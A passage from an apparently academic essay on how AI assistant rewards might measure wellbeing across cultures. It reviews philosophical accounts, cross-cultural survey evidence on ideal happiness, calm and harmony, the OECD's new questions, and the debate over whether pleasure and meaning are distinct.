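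In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) declines to give a fixed list of capabilities. He argues that a list used to assess poverty may need different capabilities from one used to assess human rights, and that people have to select and weigh them through public discussion. A "fixed and final" list could not benefit from what people learn in that discussion.

Local discussion might endorse local injustice, especially if the women who eat last are also the last to speak. But Sen argues in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that impartial scrutiny must extend beyond a nation's borders, so a community's agreement does not settle the matter. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, objects that Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about it. Sen does seem to need that assumption, though it is much smaller than assuming that ten specific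 capabilities are valuable.

A developer could turn Nussbaum's list into a grading rubric straight away. Sen's approach would take longer, because users in Egypt and Japan would need an ongoing say in which items to include and how to weight them.

### Different standards for different purposes

When the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova began her book on the science of wellbeing, she expected philosophers to define wellbeing and scientists to measure it. She recounts in *Is there a single concept of well-being?* that she came to think this division of labour was wrong, because philosophers have no single theory to offer and the theories they do have are too abstract for checking questionnaires. Nobody could deduce from hedonism, for example, whether a quality-of-life survey for people with diabetes includes the right questions.

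Alexandrova illustrates her alternative with Masha, a heavily pregnant woman who falls on the ice. A passer-by sees she is not badly hurt and judges she is fine. A close friend, who knows she regrets leaving her PhD and worries about her partner's job, judges she is not fine. A social worker looks at her savings and family support and decides she is fine. Nothing in Masha's life has changed between these judgements. Alexandrova concludes that both the threshold for doing well and the ingredients of wellbeing depend on context.

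She therefore favours what she calls mid-level theories, which concern particular kinds of people in particular circumstances. The review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives toddlers as an example. On this view, a measure can be valid for the people and purpose it serves even if no single theory underlies every measure. *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities* (Östlund, 2024) describes the opposing view, that a measure is valid only if it captures wellbeing as defined by the one true theory.

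Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, agrees with Alexandrova that the threshold for doing well varies with context. A patient can be "doing really well" a few days after an accident, by a standard that would be low for anyone else. But he denies that the ingredients of wellbeing change. If the passer-by and the friend meant different things by "OK", the friend could be told that Masha was OK and reply, "Yes. And Masha is not doing ok", which would be very odd. The friend would more naturally disagree, and the passer-by would explain that he meant physically. Fletcher thinks they are discussing different aspects of one thing, much as an electrician who calls a flat safe means only that its wiring is safe.

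Fletcher's explanation fits how people talk better than Alexandrova's, but a scientist can't use it to decide which questions to ask diabetes patients. Alexandrova's approach is more useful for that purpose, but less useful for a general assistant. Hersch observes in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that an education minister may not need an account of wellbeing as a whole, but a prime minister who divides money between schools and hospitals does. A company that trains one assistant on one reward, for everything from homework to divorce, needs such an account too. There may be no single quantity for the reward to track if Alexandrova is right. On Fletcher's view there is one, but a questionnaire that works well for one aspect of it does not measure the whole.

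### From disagreement to relativism

There could be facts about wellbeing that don't depend on what each culture believes, even though cultures disagree about it. Physicians in different traditions disagreed for centuries about what causes fevers, but fevers still had causes. Some apparent disagreements about the good life also come from different circumstances. Two couples may care equally about security in old age, but the one without a pension may want more children.

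Disagreement is still a reason for caution, because theories of wellbeing rest on considered judgements about cases like the experience machine rather than on laboratory tests. Much of the standard debate comes from Western philosophy, so if thoughtful people elsewhere judge the cases differently, philosophers should be less confident of their own verdicts. But doubt about which account is correct is no reason to think that each is correct wherever people believe it. If each were, women who went without schooling would have lost nothing as long as their society thought girls didn't need it.

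Relativism would not prevent anyone from imposing their values, since a culture that believed in spreading its own way of life would be right by its own standards. The case against imposition therefore needs a different basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so a person can hold a very demanding view of the good life and also think that nobody may force it on others. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise hold that AI developers can reject paternalism without becoming relativists, because what matters is who decides.

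Cultural disagreement matters most here. In 3:16 AM's interview *On the Science of Wellbeing*, Alexandrova warns about an undemocratic "social planner" ideology in the science of wellbeing. A company might be correct that Nadia would be better off in Dubai and still have no right to steer her there.

### How much theory an objective needs

According to Daniel Haybron and Tiberius, whose work Hersch discusses, all the major theories of wellbeing agree on what matters most for most people, such as health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering. Illness usually hurts, frustrates people's plans and limits what they can do, so hedonists, desire theorists and perfectionists can all support treating it. Hersch replies that this is enough only where the theories agree, and that elsewhere any recommendation depends on some view of wellbeing, stated or not.

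Hersch suggests a compromise for public policy that defines wellbeing as "endorsed veridical experiences". These are things that a person experiences, that she approves of and that are really happening. Each condition comes from a different family of theories. Hersch compares this to three friends who like basketball, tennis and relay racing respectively, and who agree to watch volleyball, which has a ball, no physical contact and teams.

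The compromise would rule out flattering the novelist, but it would also exclude a scientist's contribution to a cure if she never learned of it. Hersch finds this reasonable, though someone who cares deeply about how her descendants will honour her after her death might not.

Governments can also avoid many disputes that an AI assistant cannot. In *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, Hersch points out that governments stay out of much of private life and make policy for populations, not individuals. One of his examples is a woman who wants to buy her husband a birthday present but finds choosing it a torment. Buying it satisfies her desire but makes her anxious, so a desire theorist and a hedonist may disagree about whether it is good for her. A government doesn't need to settle that disagreement, but an assistant might, because people ask it for help with decisions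 like hers.

How much theory an objective needs therefore depends on what it has to do. Avoiding serious harm requires the least. Gavran Miloš counts chronic pain, coercion, social isolation and extreme dependency as harmful everywhere, and Östlund, who defends contextualism, would still rule out any account of wellbeing that accommodated systematic exploitation or physical abuse. An objective that also promotes a few widely shared goods needs agreement on those goods. Maximising a single score requires far more theory, because the company would have to know how much extra income makes up for seeing less of one's father. Theories on which both matter can still imply different answers for Nadia.

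## Do people in different cultures want the same kind of good life?

A reward based on life satisfaction treats a 9 out of 10 as better than an 8, wherever the user lives. If many people think an 8 is ideal, an assistant trained on that reward will keep trying to raise their satisfaction above the level they want. International surveys mostly measure how satisfied people are, and only a few have measured how satisfied they would like to be.

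### How much happiness people want

Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, argue that aiming to maximise happiness is typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They object to equating happiness with subjective wellbeing, because meaning, harmony or faith then count only if they improve a person's satisfaction or mood. They would make happiness one of several components, whose importance varies between people and societies.

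Their evidence comes from two surveys. Diener and colleagues published one in 2000, with 7,167 people in 41 countries, and Krys's team ran a newer one with 12,819 people in 49. Participants rated the statements of the Satisfaction With Life Scale for themselves and as they thought "the ideal or perfect person" would. The newer survey used ratings from 1 to 9, and the researchers describe a 7 as "very happy".

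In the newer survey, 97% of people set their ideal level of happiness at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the maximum but did not want to be happier. In Germany, 86% put their ideal at "very happy" or higher, while 81.5% in Bhutan and at least 70% in Ghana, Japan, Nigeria and Pakistan put it lower.

On average, the ideal was 7.45 in Northwestern Europe and 6.51 elsewhere, a gap of slightly less than one point on a nine-point scale. Krys and colleagues report this gap as 1.93 standard deviations. That figure is large because the standard deviations are of country averages, which vary much less than individuals do.

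Ideals were higher in countries that scored higher on an index of WEIRDness, even after the researchers adjusted for how satisfied people actually were (r = 0.51). But in the newer survey, Australia ranks near the bottom, close to Nigeria, and the United States ranks below Iran, Guatemala and Mexico, so high ideals seem more typical of Northwestern Europe than of the West as a whole.

The question about a perfect person is also ambiguous. Krys and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have described what they would like to be or what they felt they ought to be. They note that satisfaction can conflict with the value Japanese culture places on constant self-improvement. A Japanese participant might therefore imagine a perfect person as someone who still sees plenty to change. This would lower the score without implying that the participant wants a worse life.

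In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people more directly what they would choose for themselves. They surveyed 2,392 people in nine places, then 5,650 in 27. Participants chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave their ideal IQ and lifespan.

Most averages were between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of participants wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted perfect happiness. The wording of the happiness question helps explain this, since 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". Someone who chose 80 may have wanted to be able to grieve when a parent died.

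Hornsey and colleagues expected people to have more moderate ideals in what they call holistic cultures, those influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions tend to present good and bad as connected and always changing, so a wholly good life may seem neither possible nor desirable. In the larger survey, the average ideal was 72 in holistic cultures and 78 in the others. When participants imagined a pill that would keep them young, the median age they wanted to live to was 100 in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere. Participants wrote in the ages themselves, so a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale cannot explain this difference.

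Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian and collectivist but not holistic by this definition, had two of the four highest averages. Collectivism did not predict people's ideals for themselves in either survey. People in holistic cultures wanted somewhat less for themselves, but there was no reliable overall difference in what people wanted for their society, such as less crime or more equal opportunity.

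The two teams' results differ for some countries. Germany has one of the highest ideals in Krys's survey, but its average of 72 in Hornsey's is only a point above Japan's. Indonesia is among the lower countries in Krys's survey but fourth highest in Hornsey's. A country's "ideal level of happiness" evidently depends on how researchers ask about it, so a developer could not look up the right target for German users in either paper.

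It also isn't obvious that an assistant should aim for whatever level people call ideal. In Krys's newer survey, people in countries with higher ideals were also much more satisfied (r = 0.83). Krys and colleagues suggest that people in Northwestern Europe were able to aim high because a mild climate and relatively little disease made survival easier. If so, modest ideals elsewhere may partly reflect what people have learned to expect, like the adaptive preferences of women who grow up eating last. But they may also reflect a considered view, such as the Buddhist teaching that craving causes suffering. We can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

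Krys and colleagues give an example of officials ignoring how satisfied people want to be. Japanese students reported lower life satisfaction than students in other countries, and the OECD told Japan's government to address this. The students' average was above the midpoint of the scale, and the OECD's experts had not considered that people in Japan might aim for less. The criticism of the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the students were as happy as they wanted to be.

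### Excitement and calm

People may also differ in which pleasant feelings they want. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 124 datasets with more than 31,000 participants, collected over two decades. Participants rated how much they actually felt states such as excited, calm and dull, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), and then how much they would ideally like to feel each one.

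Tsai and two colleagues predicted in 2006 that European Americans would value excitement more than East Asians do, and that East Asians would value calm more. They reasoned that American culture encourages people to change their surroundings to suit themselves, and excitement helps people act. East Asian cultures, they thought, encourage people to adjust to those around them, and calm helps people pay attention.

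As predicted, European Americans valued excitement and similar states more than East Asians did, by 0.32 standard deviations. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve, about 63% of European Americans value excitement more than the average East Asian does, where 50% would mean no difference. Contrary to the second prediction, European Americans now value calm slightly more than East Asians do. Their wish for calm has grown a little since 2002, perhaps because they also report feeling worse. Both groups wanted calm more than excitement.

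The gap was larger for unpleasant, low-energy states such as dullness. Neither group wanted much of these, but East Asians minded them less, by 0.51 standard deviations. Differences in how people actually felt were generally smaller, at only 0.08 for excitement. Affect balance doesn't account for these differences in what people want, so a dull afternoon lowers everyone's score by the same amount, whether or not they mind it.

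### Balance, harmony and other people

Researchers often associate balance and harmony with Asia. Krys and colleagues call a sense of harmony a key part of the good life in Confucian Asia, though they also find it in several strands of African thought. The Gallup World Poll began asking about balance and harmony in 2020. The OECD (2025) lists some of the questions, including how often "the various aspects" of people's lives are in balance and how often people are "in harmony with those around" them.

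In a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2022*, Tim Lomas and colleagues used the first year's answers to test whether these concerns are specifically Eastern. They found that most people in nearly every country preferred a calm life to an exciting one, which fits well with Tsai's results for calm. People in several rich Western countries were among the most likely to say their lives were in balance. An objective that included balance only for users in Asia would therefore leave out something that many people elsewhere want too.

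Cultures may differ more in how much a person's happiness depends on other people's. In a 2009 study by Yukiko Uchida and Shinobu Kitayama, Americans and Japanese described happiness in their own words. The Americans tended to connect it with personal achievement and the Japanese with getting along with others. The Japanese were also more likely to mention that happiness can disrupt relationships, for example by making other people envious.

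Uchida and Hidefumi Hitokoto later developed the concept of interdependent happiness. According to Krys and colleagues, it consists of harmony with other people, ordinariness, and quiescence (a quiet life). On this view, if Nadia took the job in Dubai and her father became lonely, her happiness would suffer even if she loved the work. She might consider his loneliness when rating her satisfaction with life, but the question doesn't require it.

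Some people are wary of happiness itself. According to Krys and colleagues, a 2014 review by Mohsen Joshanloo and Dan Weijers found four such beliefs: that happiness makes misfortune more likely, that pursuing it makes someone a worse person, that attaining it is bad for the happy person and others, and that pursuing it is bad for others. Joshanloo and Weijers think these beliefs are most common outside WEIRD societies, though they also occur within them.

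People can hold these beliefs without preferring to be unhappy. Someone who fears that joy will bring bad luck presumably prefers joy to bad luck. The belief that pursuing happiness makes people selfish is a greater problem for an AI system, because a user who held it could object to an assistant optimising her happiness at all, even if it succeeded.

### What people think a question is asking

People who want the same things can give different answers because they understand the question differently. An experiment with the Cantril ladder shows how much the wording can matter. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,581 British adults to five versions of the question. One group got the original. The second group's version left out the ladder, and the third's also left out the words "bottom" and "top". The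 other two groups' scales ended in either the happiest or the most harmonious life. Everyone then described in their own words what the top of the scale meant to them.

In the original version of the question, 17.3% of the words people used for the top of the ladder concerned power or money. The share fell to about 11% in the version without the ladder and to about 7% in the version without "bottom" and "top". It fell to about 5%, the lowest share, when the question asked about the most harmonious life, which made people think more of relationships and peace. Ratings on the original ladder were also the most closely linked to where people placed themselves in society. Even on the original ladder, though, most of the words had nothing to do with power or money.

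Nilsson and colleagues also asked which step people would prefer to be on. Fewer than a third chose 10, although the question defines 10 as the best possible life "for you". Anyone who took that definition literally should have chosen 10. The others may have thought of the top as great wealth or power and not wanted that much of it. The average preferred step was 8.4 on the original question and about 8.9 on the version without the ladder.

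This makes the evidence on ideals harder to interpret, because people who choose less than the maximum may be rejecting the researchers' picture of a perfect life rather than wellbeing itself. It also shows that answers below the maximum are common in a rich Western country. The experiment cannot establish whether the ladder has the same associations in Arabic or Japanese.

Interviews can show how people understand survey questions. In March and April 2021, Gallup tested draft questions for the Global Flourishing Study in 22 countries and 19 languages. In one set of interviews, 116 people answered questions and then explained in their own words what some of the questions meant. Researchers later compared the explanations of five questions, including ones about whether life is worthwhile and whether people feel discriminated against.

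For each question, fewer than 10% of participants had a lot of difficulty, and more than 95% gave an explanation that matched the question. The researchers found a common core of meaning for all five questions. When asked about giving up happiness, for instance, people in almost every country thought of putting off or sacrificing some short-term pleasure.

Beyond that core, people understood the questions differently. Kenyans variously took the question about a worthwhile life to be about satisfaction, contentment, or benefiting themselves and others. Egyptians differed so much in how they understood the question about giving up happiness that the researchers found no common interpretation. In the Philippines, some people counted membership of a fraternity or gang as a reason for discrimination.

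These results suggest that gross misunderstandings of the questions were uncommon. They are much weaker evidence about differences between countries, because most countries had only five participants. One unusual Kenyan would be a fifth of the Kenyan sample. Two people can also explain a question in the same words while having different standards for what counts as a worthwhile life.

### The OECD's new questions

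In June 2025, Conal Smith and three colleagues published a review for the OECD of what existing measures leave out. They identified four gaps:

- pleasant feelings with little excitement in them, such as peace of mind
- relational affect, or feelings that make sense only in relation to other people
- social wellbeing
- relational wellbeing

The last two cover more than the individual, such as how well a person's family is doing. Smith and colleagues found limited evidence that most existing measures of these things are reliable and valid, so they proposed a set of questions for further testing.

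The OECD's 2025 guidelines include eleven experimental questions. The first asks how well the respondent's family is doing, from 0 to 10, and has a separate answer for people with no family. Statistics New Zealand developed this question for Te Kupenga, a survey of Māori wellbeing, and later adapted it for the general population. The next three ask how often people's minds are at ease, how often they feel connected to something bigger than themselves and how often they feel that their actions help those around them. The question about connection is deliberately worded without mentioning a god or a religion.

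The other seven ask about the previous day. One asks whether people felt treated with respect. The other six come from Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Survey and ask whether they felt envious, compassionate, forgiving, fearful, generous or selfish.

The Māori question could change what an assistant learns to recommend. If the imaginary company rewarded the assistant for improving users' ratings of their families' lives as well as their own, advice to stay near an ageing father would score higher than it does on life satisfaction alone. This reward would also make the assistant responsible for relatives who had never agreed to use it.

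The Bhutanese questions are harder to use as a reward, because a higher score is not always better. A person who felt no forgiveness yesterday may have had nobody to forgive. The OECD also changed the questions to use a scale from 0 to 10 and ask only about yesterday, so evidence from Bhutan may not apply to the new versions. A government that surveys thousands of people can average out unusual days more easily than an assistant that follows one user.

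The OECD lists possible questions about balance and harmony, connection to future generations and connection to nature, but does not recommend a specific question for any of them. It calls balance and harmony universally relevant but says there is not yet enough evidence to choose the best wording. One of the questions about nature shows overlapping circles for the person and the natural world, so it can't be used in a telephone survey.

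### Shared goods, different weights

People in every country that researchers have surveyed seem to want many of the same things. In Hornsey's larger survey, average ideals for the five personal goods ranged from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico, so people everywhere wanted a good deal of health, freedom and happiness. People in every group that Tsai and colleagues compared wanted to feel better than they did. This supports the view that people nearly everywhere value similar domains of life, which Ruan and colleagues rely on. There is less evidence about meaning. Krys and colleagues knew of only one study that had compared how meaningful people find their lives across many countries.

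The studies by Krys, Hornsey and Tsai don't show how people would weight these goods, because participants did not have to choose between improvements in different goods. People with the same ideal level of a good may still give it different weights. For example, two people may both want 80 out of 100 for pleasure, but only one may be willing to give up an evening with friends to get there.

There is some evidence that priorities differ. In Shalom Schwartz's research on values, which Krys and colleagues cite, seven cultural orientations were compared. The one that includes pleasure and enjoying life received the second-lowest support, and egalitarianism received the highest. But people may rank equality first because they think it matters morally, without thinking it makes their own lives better.

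Religion is a clearer example. Krys and colleagues report that differences between societies account for about half of the variation in how important people say religion is. Religion matters little to most people in secular Western societies and a great deal in much of the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. If a better-paid shift clashes with Friday prayers, users in Stockholm and Karachi may need opposite advice from an AI assistant about whether to take it, even if they agree that money and spiritual life are both good.

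The other half of that variation is within societies, so some users in Stockholm would refuse the shift and some in Karachi would take it. The feelings people value also vary within cultural groups. In Tsai's data, South Koreans valued excitement 0.85 standard deviations more than Japanese people did, more than twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole. In all three groups that Tsai and colleagues compared, older people wanted less excitement than younger people, and women wanted more calm than men.

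Hornsey and colleagues also found that richer people had higher ideals, and that the gap between holistic and other cultures was wider among people on lower incomes. Their participants came from online panels, and about 41% of those in the first survey had a higher education degree. Such samples may make cultures look more alike than they are, because they include fewer people on lower incomes.

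## Are pleasure and meaning one thing or two, and which should be measured?

The imaginary company asks its users only how satisfied they are with life. If satisfied people nearly always find their lives meaningful too, asking about meaning would add little. Some psychologists think this is roughly true, and that their colleagues have been giving new names to the same wellbeing. Others think satisfaction and good moods leave out much of what makes a life go well.

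### Two traditions and an ambiguous word

Research in the hedonic tradition mostly follows Diener's 1984 model, which combines life satisfaction with frequent pleasant feelings and few unpleasant ones. The name "hedonic" is loose, because life satisfaction is a judgement and need not involve any particular feeling.

Research in the eudaimonic tradition, which includes Ryff's six dimensions, is about how people live and function. In *Measuring Eudaimonic Components of Subjective Well-Being*, a review for the OECD, Abdallah and Mahoney (2024) report the criticism that her theory doesn't explain why there should be exactly these six. Self-determination theory, which Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed to explain motivation, gives a reason for its shorter list. It holds that people everywhere have three basic psychological needs that they must satisfy to thrive: autonomy (feeling that one's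 actions are one's own), competence (feeling able to do things well) and relatedness (feeling close to other people).

The word "eudaimonic" can refer to a person's motives, actions or feelings. A medical student may want to become an excellent doctor, spend her evenings studying and feel that her work is worthwhile. She could also want and do the same things while feeling that it is all pointless. Abdallah and Mahoney point out that Ryff's questionnaire mixes these categories. One item, "I tend to be influenced by people with strong opinions", describes behaviour, while another is about feeling in charge of one's situation. Self-determination theorists have also been unclear about whether satisfying the three needs constitutes wellbeing or only causes it.

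### The case for a single wellbeing

Kashdan, Biswas-Diener and King argued in *Reconsidering happiness* (2008) that the distinction between pleasure and meaning comes from philosophy and does not translate well to science, partly because researchers define eudaimonia poorly and measure it inconsistently. These problems persist. In *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)* (2025), Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan count at least 63 separate elements across measures of eudaimonia.

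The statistical evidence that wellbeing is one thing comes mainly from latent correlations, which estimate how closely two unobserved quantities go together after allowing for random error in people's answers. A latent correlation of 1 would mean that nobody could tell the two apart from the data. In 2016, David Disabato and four colleagues reported a latent correlation of 0.96 between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing among 7,617 adults. The sample covered 109 countries, according to The Creativity Post's *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?*, and the correlation was above 0.90 in each of seven world regions.

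*Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) compared Martin Seligman's newer PERMA model with Diener's subjective wellbeing in 517 American adults. PERMA consists of positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Its latent correlation with subjective wellbeing was 0.98. Some overlap was inevitable because both models include positive emotions, but the correlation was still 0.95 when the researchers removed happiness and positive emotions from the analysis. The two models also had nearly the same correlations with 24 character strengths, such as curiosity and self-regulation. When the researchers sorted participants by their pattern of answers, they found high, medium and low groups, and no group that was satisfied but lacked meaning, or the reverse.

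Goodman and colleagues do not conclude that meaning and pleasure are the same, and their results would not support that conclusion. Their individual measures had an average correlation of 0.61, and engagement correlated with life satisfaction at only 0.38. The 0.98 is much higher because a factor captures only what its components share. The PERMA factor therefore leaves out any part of meaning that is unrelated to relationships or accomplishment. The result counts against treating PERMA as a new kind of wellbeing, but it does not make a question about meaning redundant.

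Disabato and colleagues now propose a hierarchy, like the one many psychologists use for intelligence. General wellbeing is at the top, and specific characteristics such as positive affect and purpose in life are at the bottom. Researchers can study whichever level suits their question. Disabato and colleagues restrict the framework to WEIRD populations because most of the evidence comes from those populations.

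For *A new lens on wellbeing*, Singh, Nagpal and Jaseel (2026) gave 1,795 adults in India, mostly students, a questionnaire on financial, physical, social, eudaimonic and hedonic wellbeing. Among those who answered in English, eudaimonic wellbeing was almost inseparable from the general factor (a loading of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum), while physical wellbeing was more distinct (0.80). Among those who answered in Hindi, all five loadings were between 0.94 and 0.98. It would be surprising if money and meaning were almost the same thing for Hindi speakers, and people who pick similar numbers throughout a long questionnaire would produce the same pattern.

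### The case for keeping them apart

Alan Waterman replied to Kashdan and colleagues in the same journal in 2008. He had long defined eudaimonia as the feelings that accompany behaviour in line with a person's true potential. On this definition, a pianist may feel something while practising that she would not feel in a hot bath, even if she enjoys both. Ryan and Huta (2009), in *Wellness as healthy functioning or wellness as happiness*, admitted that eudaimonic research was young and varied. They used subjective wellbeing as an indicator, but thought that making it the only conception of wellness would leave researchers with fewer ideas to test.

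Joshanloo (2015), in *Revisiting the Empirical Distinction Between Hedonic and Eudaimonic Aspects of Well-Being*, argued that the very high correlations between the hedonic and eudaimonic factors came partly from the usual method of analysis, which allows each scale to reflect only one factor. For example, Ryff's environmental mastery scale, which is about coping with everyday demands, belongs to the eudaimonic factor, but people who cope well also tend to be cheerful. Since the method cannot link mastery to the hedonic factor directly, it overestimates the correlation between the two factors.

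Joshanloo analysed answers from 3,986 American adults on three factors: hedonic wellbeing, Ryff's psychological wellbeing and social wellbeing (such as belonging to a community and contributing to society). The average correlation between the factors was 0.71 with the usual method and 0.47 with a newer one that lets every scale reflect every factor. The newer method also fitted the data better. Joshanloo and colleagues have since found a similar structure in several other countries.

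The newer method has not settled the dispute. Disabato and colleagues object that the factors it separates don't quite match the original ones, because self-acceptance and mastery fall closer to subjective wellbeing than to the rest of Ryff's scales. Goodman and colleagues also tried the method, and their two factors still correlated at 0.85.

The simple correlations in Joshanloo's data do not depend on either method. Life satisfaction correlated at 0.44 with purpose in life and at 0.23 with autonomy. Short questionnaires are imprecise, which lowers these correlations, but correcting for this with Joshanloo's reported reliabilities raises them only to about 0.65 and 0.34. Life satisfaction therefore predicted these Americans' sense of purpose fairly well but their autonomy only weakly.

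### Wanting pleasure and wanting to grow

Pleasure and eudaimonia are easier to tell apart when researchers ask about motives. In the Hedonic and Eudaimonic Motives for Activities scale (HEMA), people rate how much they typically seek things like pleasure, relaxation or the chance to develop a skill, whether or not they succeed.

*Measuring hedonia and eudaimonia as motives for activities* (Bujacz, Vittersø and colleagues, 2014) compared 386 young Polish adults with 429 English-speaking North American students. It tested a version of the questionnaire without "seeking enjoyment", because the Polish translation of that phrase could suggest achieving a goal. *The Hedonic and Eudaimonic Motives for Activities* (Asano, Igarashi and Tsukamoto, 2020) tested a Japanese version on 1,892 adults. In all three samples, the hedonic motives split into a wish for pleasure and a wish for comfort. The table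 gives the latent correlations.

| Sample | Pleasure and eudaimonic motives | Comfort and eudaimonic motives | Pleasure and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland (Bujacz and colleagues) | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| North America (Bujacz and colleagues) | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Japan (Asano and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

In all three samples, people who seek fun are more likely to seek excellence than people who seek rest are. The correlations vary a good deal in size, but some of that variation may have nothing to do with culture. The Japanese participants averaged 50 years old and the others about 20, and nobody has checked that the Japanese version of the questionnaire works like the other two. Bujacz and colleagues used two statistical methods, and only one showed a reliable difference between Poland and North America in the link between pleasure and eudaimonic motives. They also found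 that the two groups' average scores were not comparable, so the data cannot show whether Poles seek pleasure more than North Americans do.

In Japan, eudaimonic motives and the wish for pleasure predicted life satisfaction about equally well (correlations of 0.27 and 0.26), but eudaimonic motives better predicted scores on Ryff's scales of psychological well-being (0.50 against 0.36). A company that measured only life satisfaction would see little difference between users who mostly want fun and users who mostly want to learn, although the two groups would presumably want different things from an assistant.

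### What a correlation of 0.96 allows

Even if satisfaction and meaning had a correlation of 0.96 everywhere, a developer could not safely substitute one for the other as a training reward. For example, five users might rate both from 0 to 10, before and after a year with an assistant that has learned to recommend undemanding evening activities.

| User | Satisfaction before | Meaning before | Satisfaction after | Meaning after |
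|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Suppose the correlation between people's scores for satisfaction and meaning in life is 0.96 before they start using an AI assistant. A year later, everyone's satisfaction score is one point higher and everyone's meaning score is one point lower. The correlation is still 0.96, because adding or subtracting the same amount for everyone doesn't change it. A company that measured only satisfaction would count the year as a success. If it then checked the correlation, it would wrongly conclude that satisfaction was still a good guide to meaning.

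The correlation compares different users' scores at a given time, but training depends on what makes a single user's score change, and something can change one score without changing the other. Working through the night on a thesis may add a lot to a student's sense of purpose without improving her mood. There is also some evidence that different people do well on the two kinds of measure. Among American adults, those who scored higher on Ryff's scales than on satisfaction and mood were younger, better educated and more open to new experiences than those with the opposite pattern.

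The example does not show that an assistant that raised satisfaction would damage meaning. Disabato and colleagues cite experiments in which people found more meaning in life when they were in a good mood, so raising satisfaction might well raise meaning too. But the company would have to measure both to find out.

### Satisfied Swedes

Life evaluation and meaning differ most clearly in comparisons between countries. In *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, 2025), Sweden ranked second of 22 countries for life evaluation but 19th for meaning. Countries with higher income per person generally reported higher life evaluations but tended to report less meaning and purpose. Many middle-income countries also scored higher than rich ones on relationships and character.

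Shigehiro Oishi and Diener reported a similar pattern in 2014, using Gallup World Poll data from 132 countries. People in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poorer countries were more likely to say that their lives had meaning, partly because they were more religious.

These findings are compatible with the very high correlations among individuals. The most satisfied people may also find the most meaning, both within Sweden and within a much poorer country, but Swedes can still report more satisfaction and less meaning on average than people in the poorer country. A strong correlation within every country therefore does not show whether countries will rank in the same order on both measures.

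VanderWeele warns that people in different languages and settings may interpret the questions and answer scales differently, which could affect the rankings. But a general Swedish preference for high numbers wouldn't explain Sweden's fall of 17 places, because it would raise scores on meaning as well as satisfaction. The difference in interpretation would have to be specific to the meaning question. For example, religious people may be used to describing their lives as having a purpose, and so agree more readily that they do.

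VanderWeele suggests that Western countries may have given up too much for economic gain and that religious communities help people flourish. Across countries in the study, people who regularly attend services report considerably higher flourishing. Adults who remember attending as children also do better, after adjustment for many other features of their childhoods. This is some evidence that religious communities help, although people who are doing well may remember their childhoods differently.

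As with Egypt's two rankings, the choice of question could determine whether Swedes were among the first or the last to get the company's free coaching. If religious attendance does increase meaning, an assistant rewarded for meaning might also recommend church to secular Swedes, many of whom would object even if attending made their lives more meaningful.

### Whether autonomy is a Western ingredient

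The eudaimonic lists, like measures of satisfaction, come from particular cultures, so measuring meaning and functioning as well as satisfaction may not be fairer to cultures that care less about personal happiness. Waterman's theory draws on an individualist philosophy in which pursuing self-interest is good for society. Abdallah and Mahoney say that, on his original account, one person's true potential might lie in helping others and another's in making as much money as possible. Other psychologists in the tradition, including Corey Keyes and Joar Vittersø, have made contributing to a community or caring for others part of eudaimonia.

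Autonomy is the most disputed item, because high scorers on Ryff's scale are people who resist social pressure. In 2008, Ryff and Burton Singer called autonomy the most Western of her six dimensions. Disabato and colleagues leave it out of their example hierarchy because it is unclear whether it applies in other cultures.

Self-determination theorists reply that a person acts autonomously, in their sense, if she endorses what she is doing, whether or not she is following other people's wishes. Suppose Nadia turns down the job in Dubai because her father asks her to stay. This would lower her autonomy score on Ryff's scale. In self-determination theory, she is autonomous if she agrees that a daughter should stay near her father, but not if she stays because she fears what the neighbours will say. A colleague who moves to Dubai only because all his friends expect him to may look independent,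 but by the same standard he is not autonomous.

Disabato and colleagues cite two studies, by Valery Chirkov and colleagues in 2003 and Shi Yu and colleagues in 2018, as evidence that autonomy in this sense is consistently associated with subjective wellbeing across cultures. This is a good reason to think that endorsing one's own actions benefits people outside the West too. But it does not show that autonomy is part of wellbeing rather than a cause of it, or how much weight autonomy should have against values such as family harmony.

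The reply also works better for the definition than for the questionnaires. One scale asks people whether they feel "free to decide for myself how to live my life". Nadia might say no because she and her family decide such things together, yet still fully endorse the way she lives. Psychologists also interpret the concept differently. Abdallah and Mahoney stress that it is more than freedom to do what one wants, whereas Disabato and colleagues describe it as freedom to act as one wishes. Users who see only the question are unlikely to agree on what it means.

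Adaptive preferences are also a problem for measuring autonomy by endorsement. A woman who has grown up believing that she should eat last may fully endorse that rule. She could then score high for autonomy under self-determination theory, even if the theory can be defended against the charge of individualism.

### One question each

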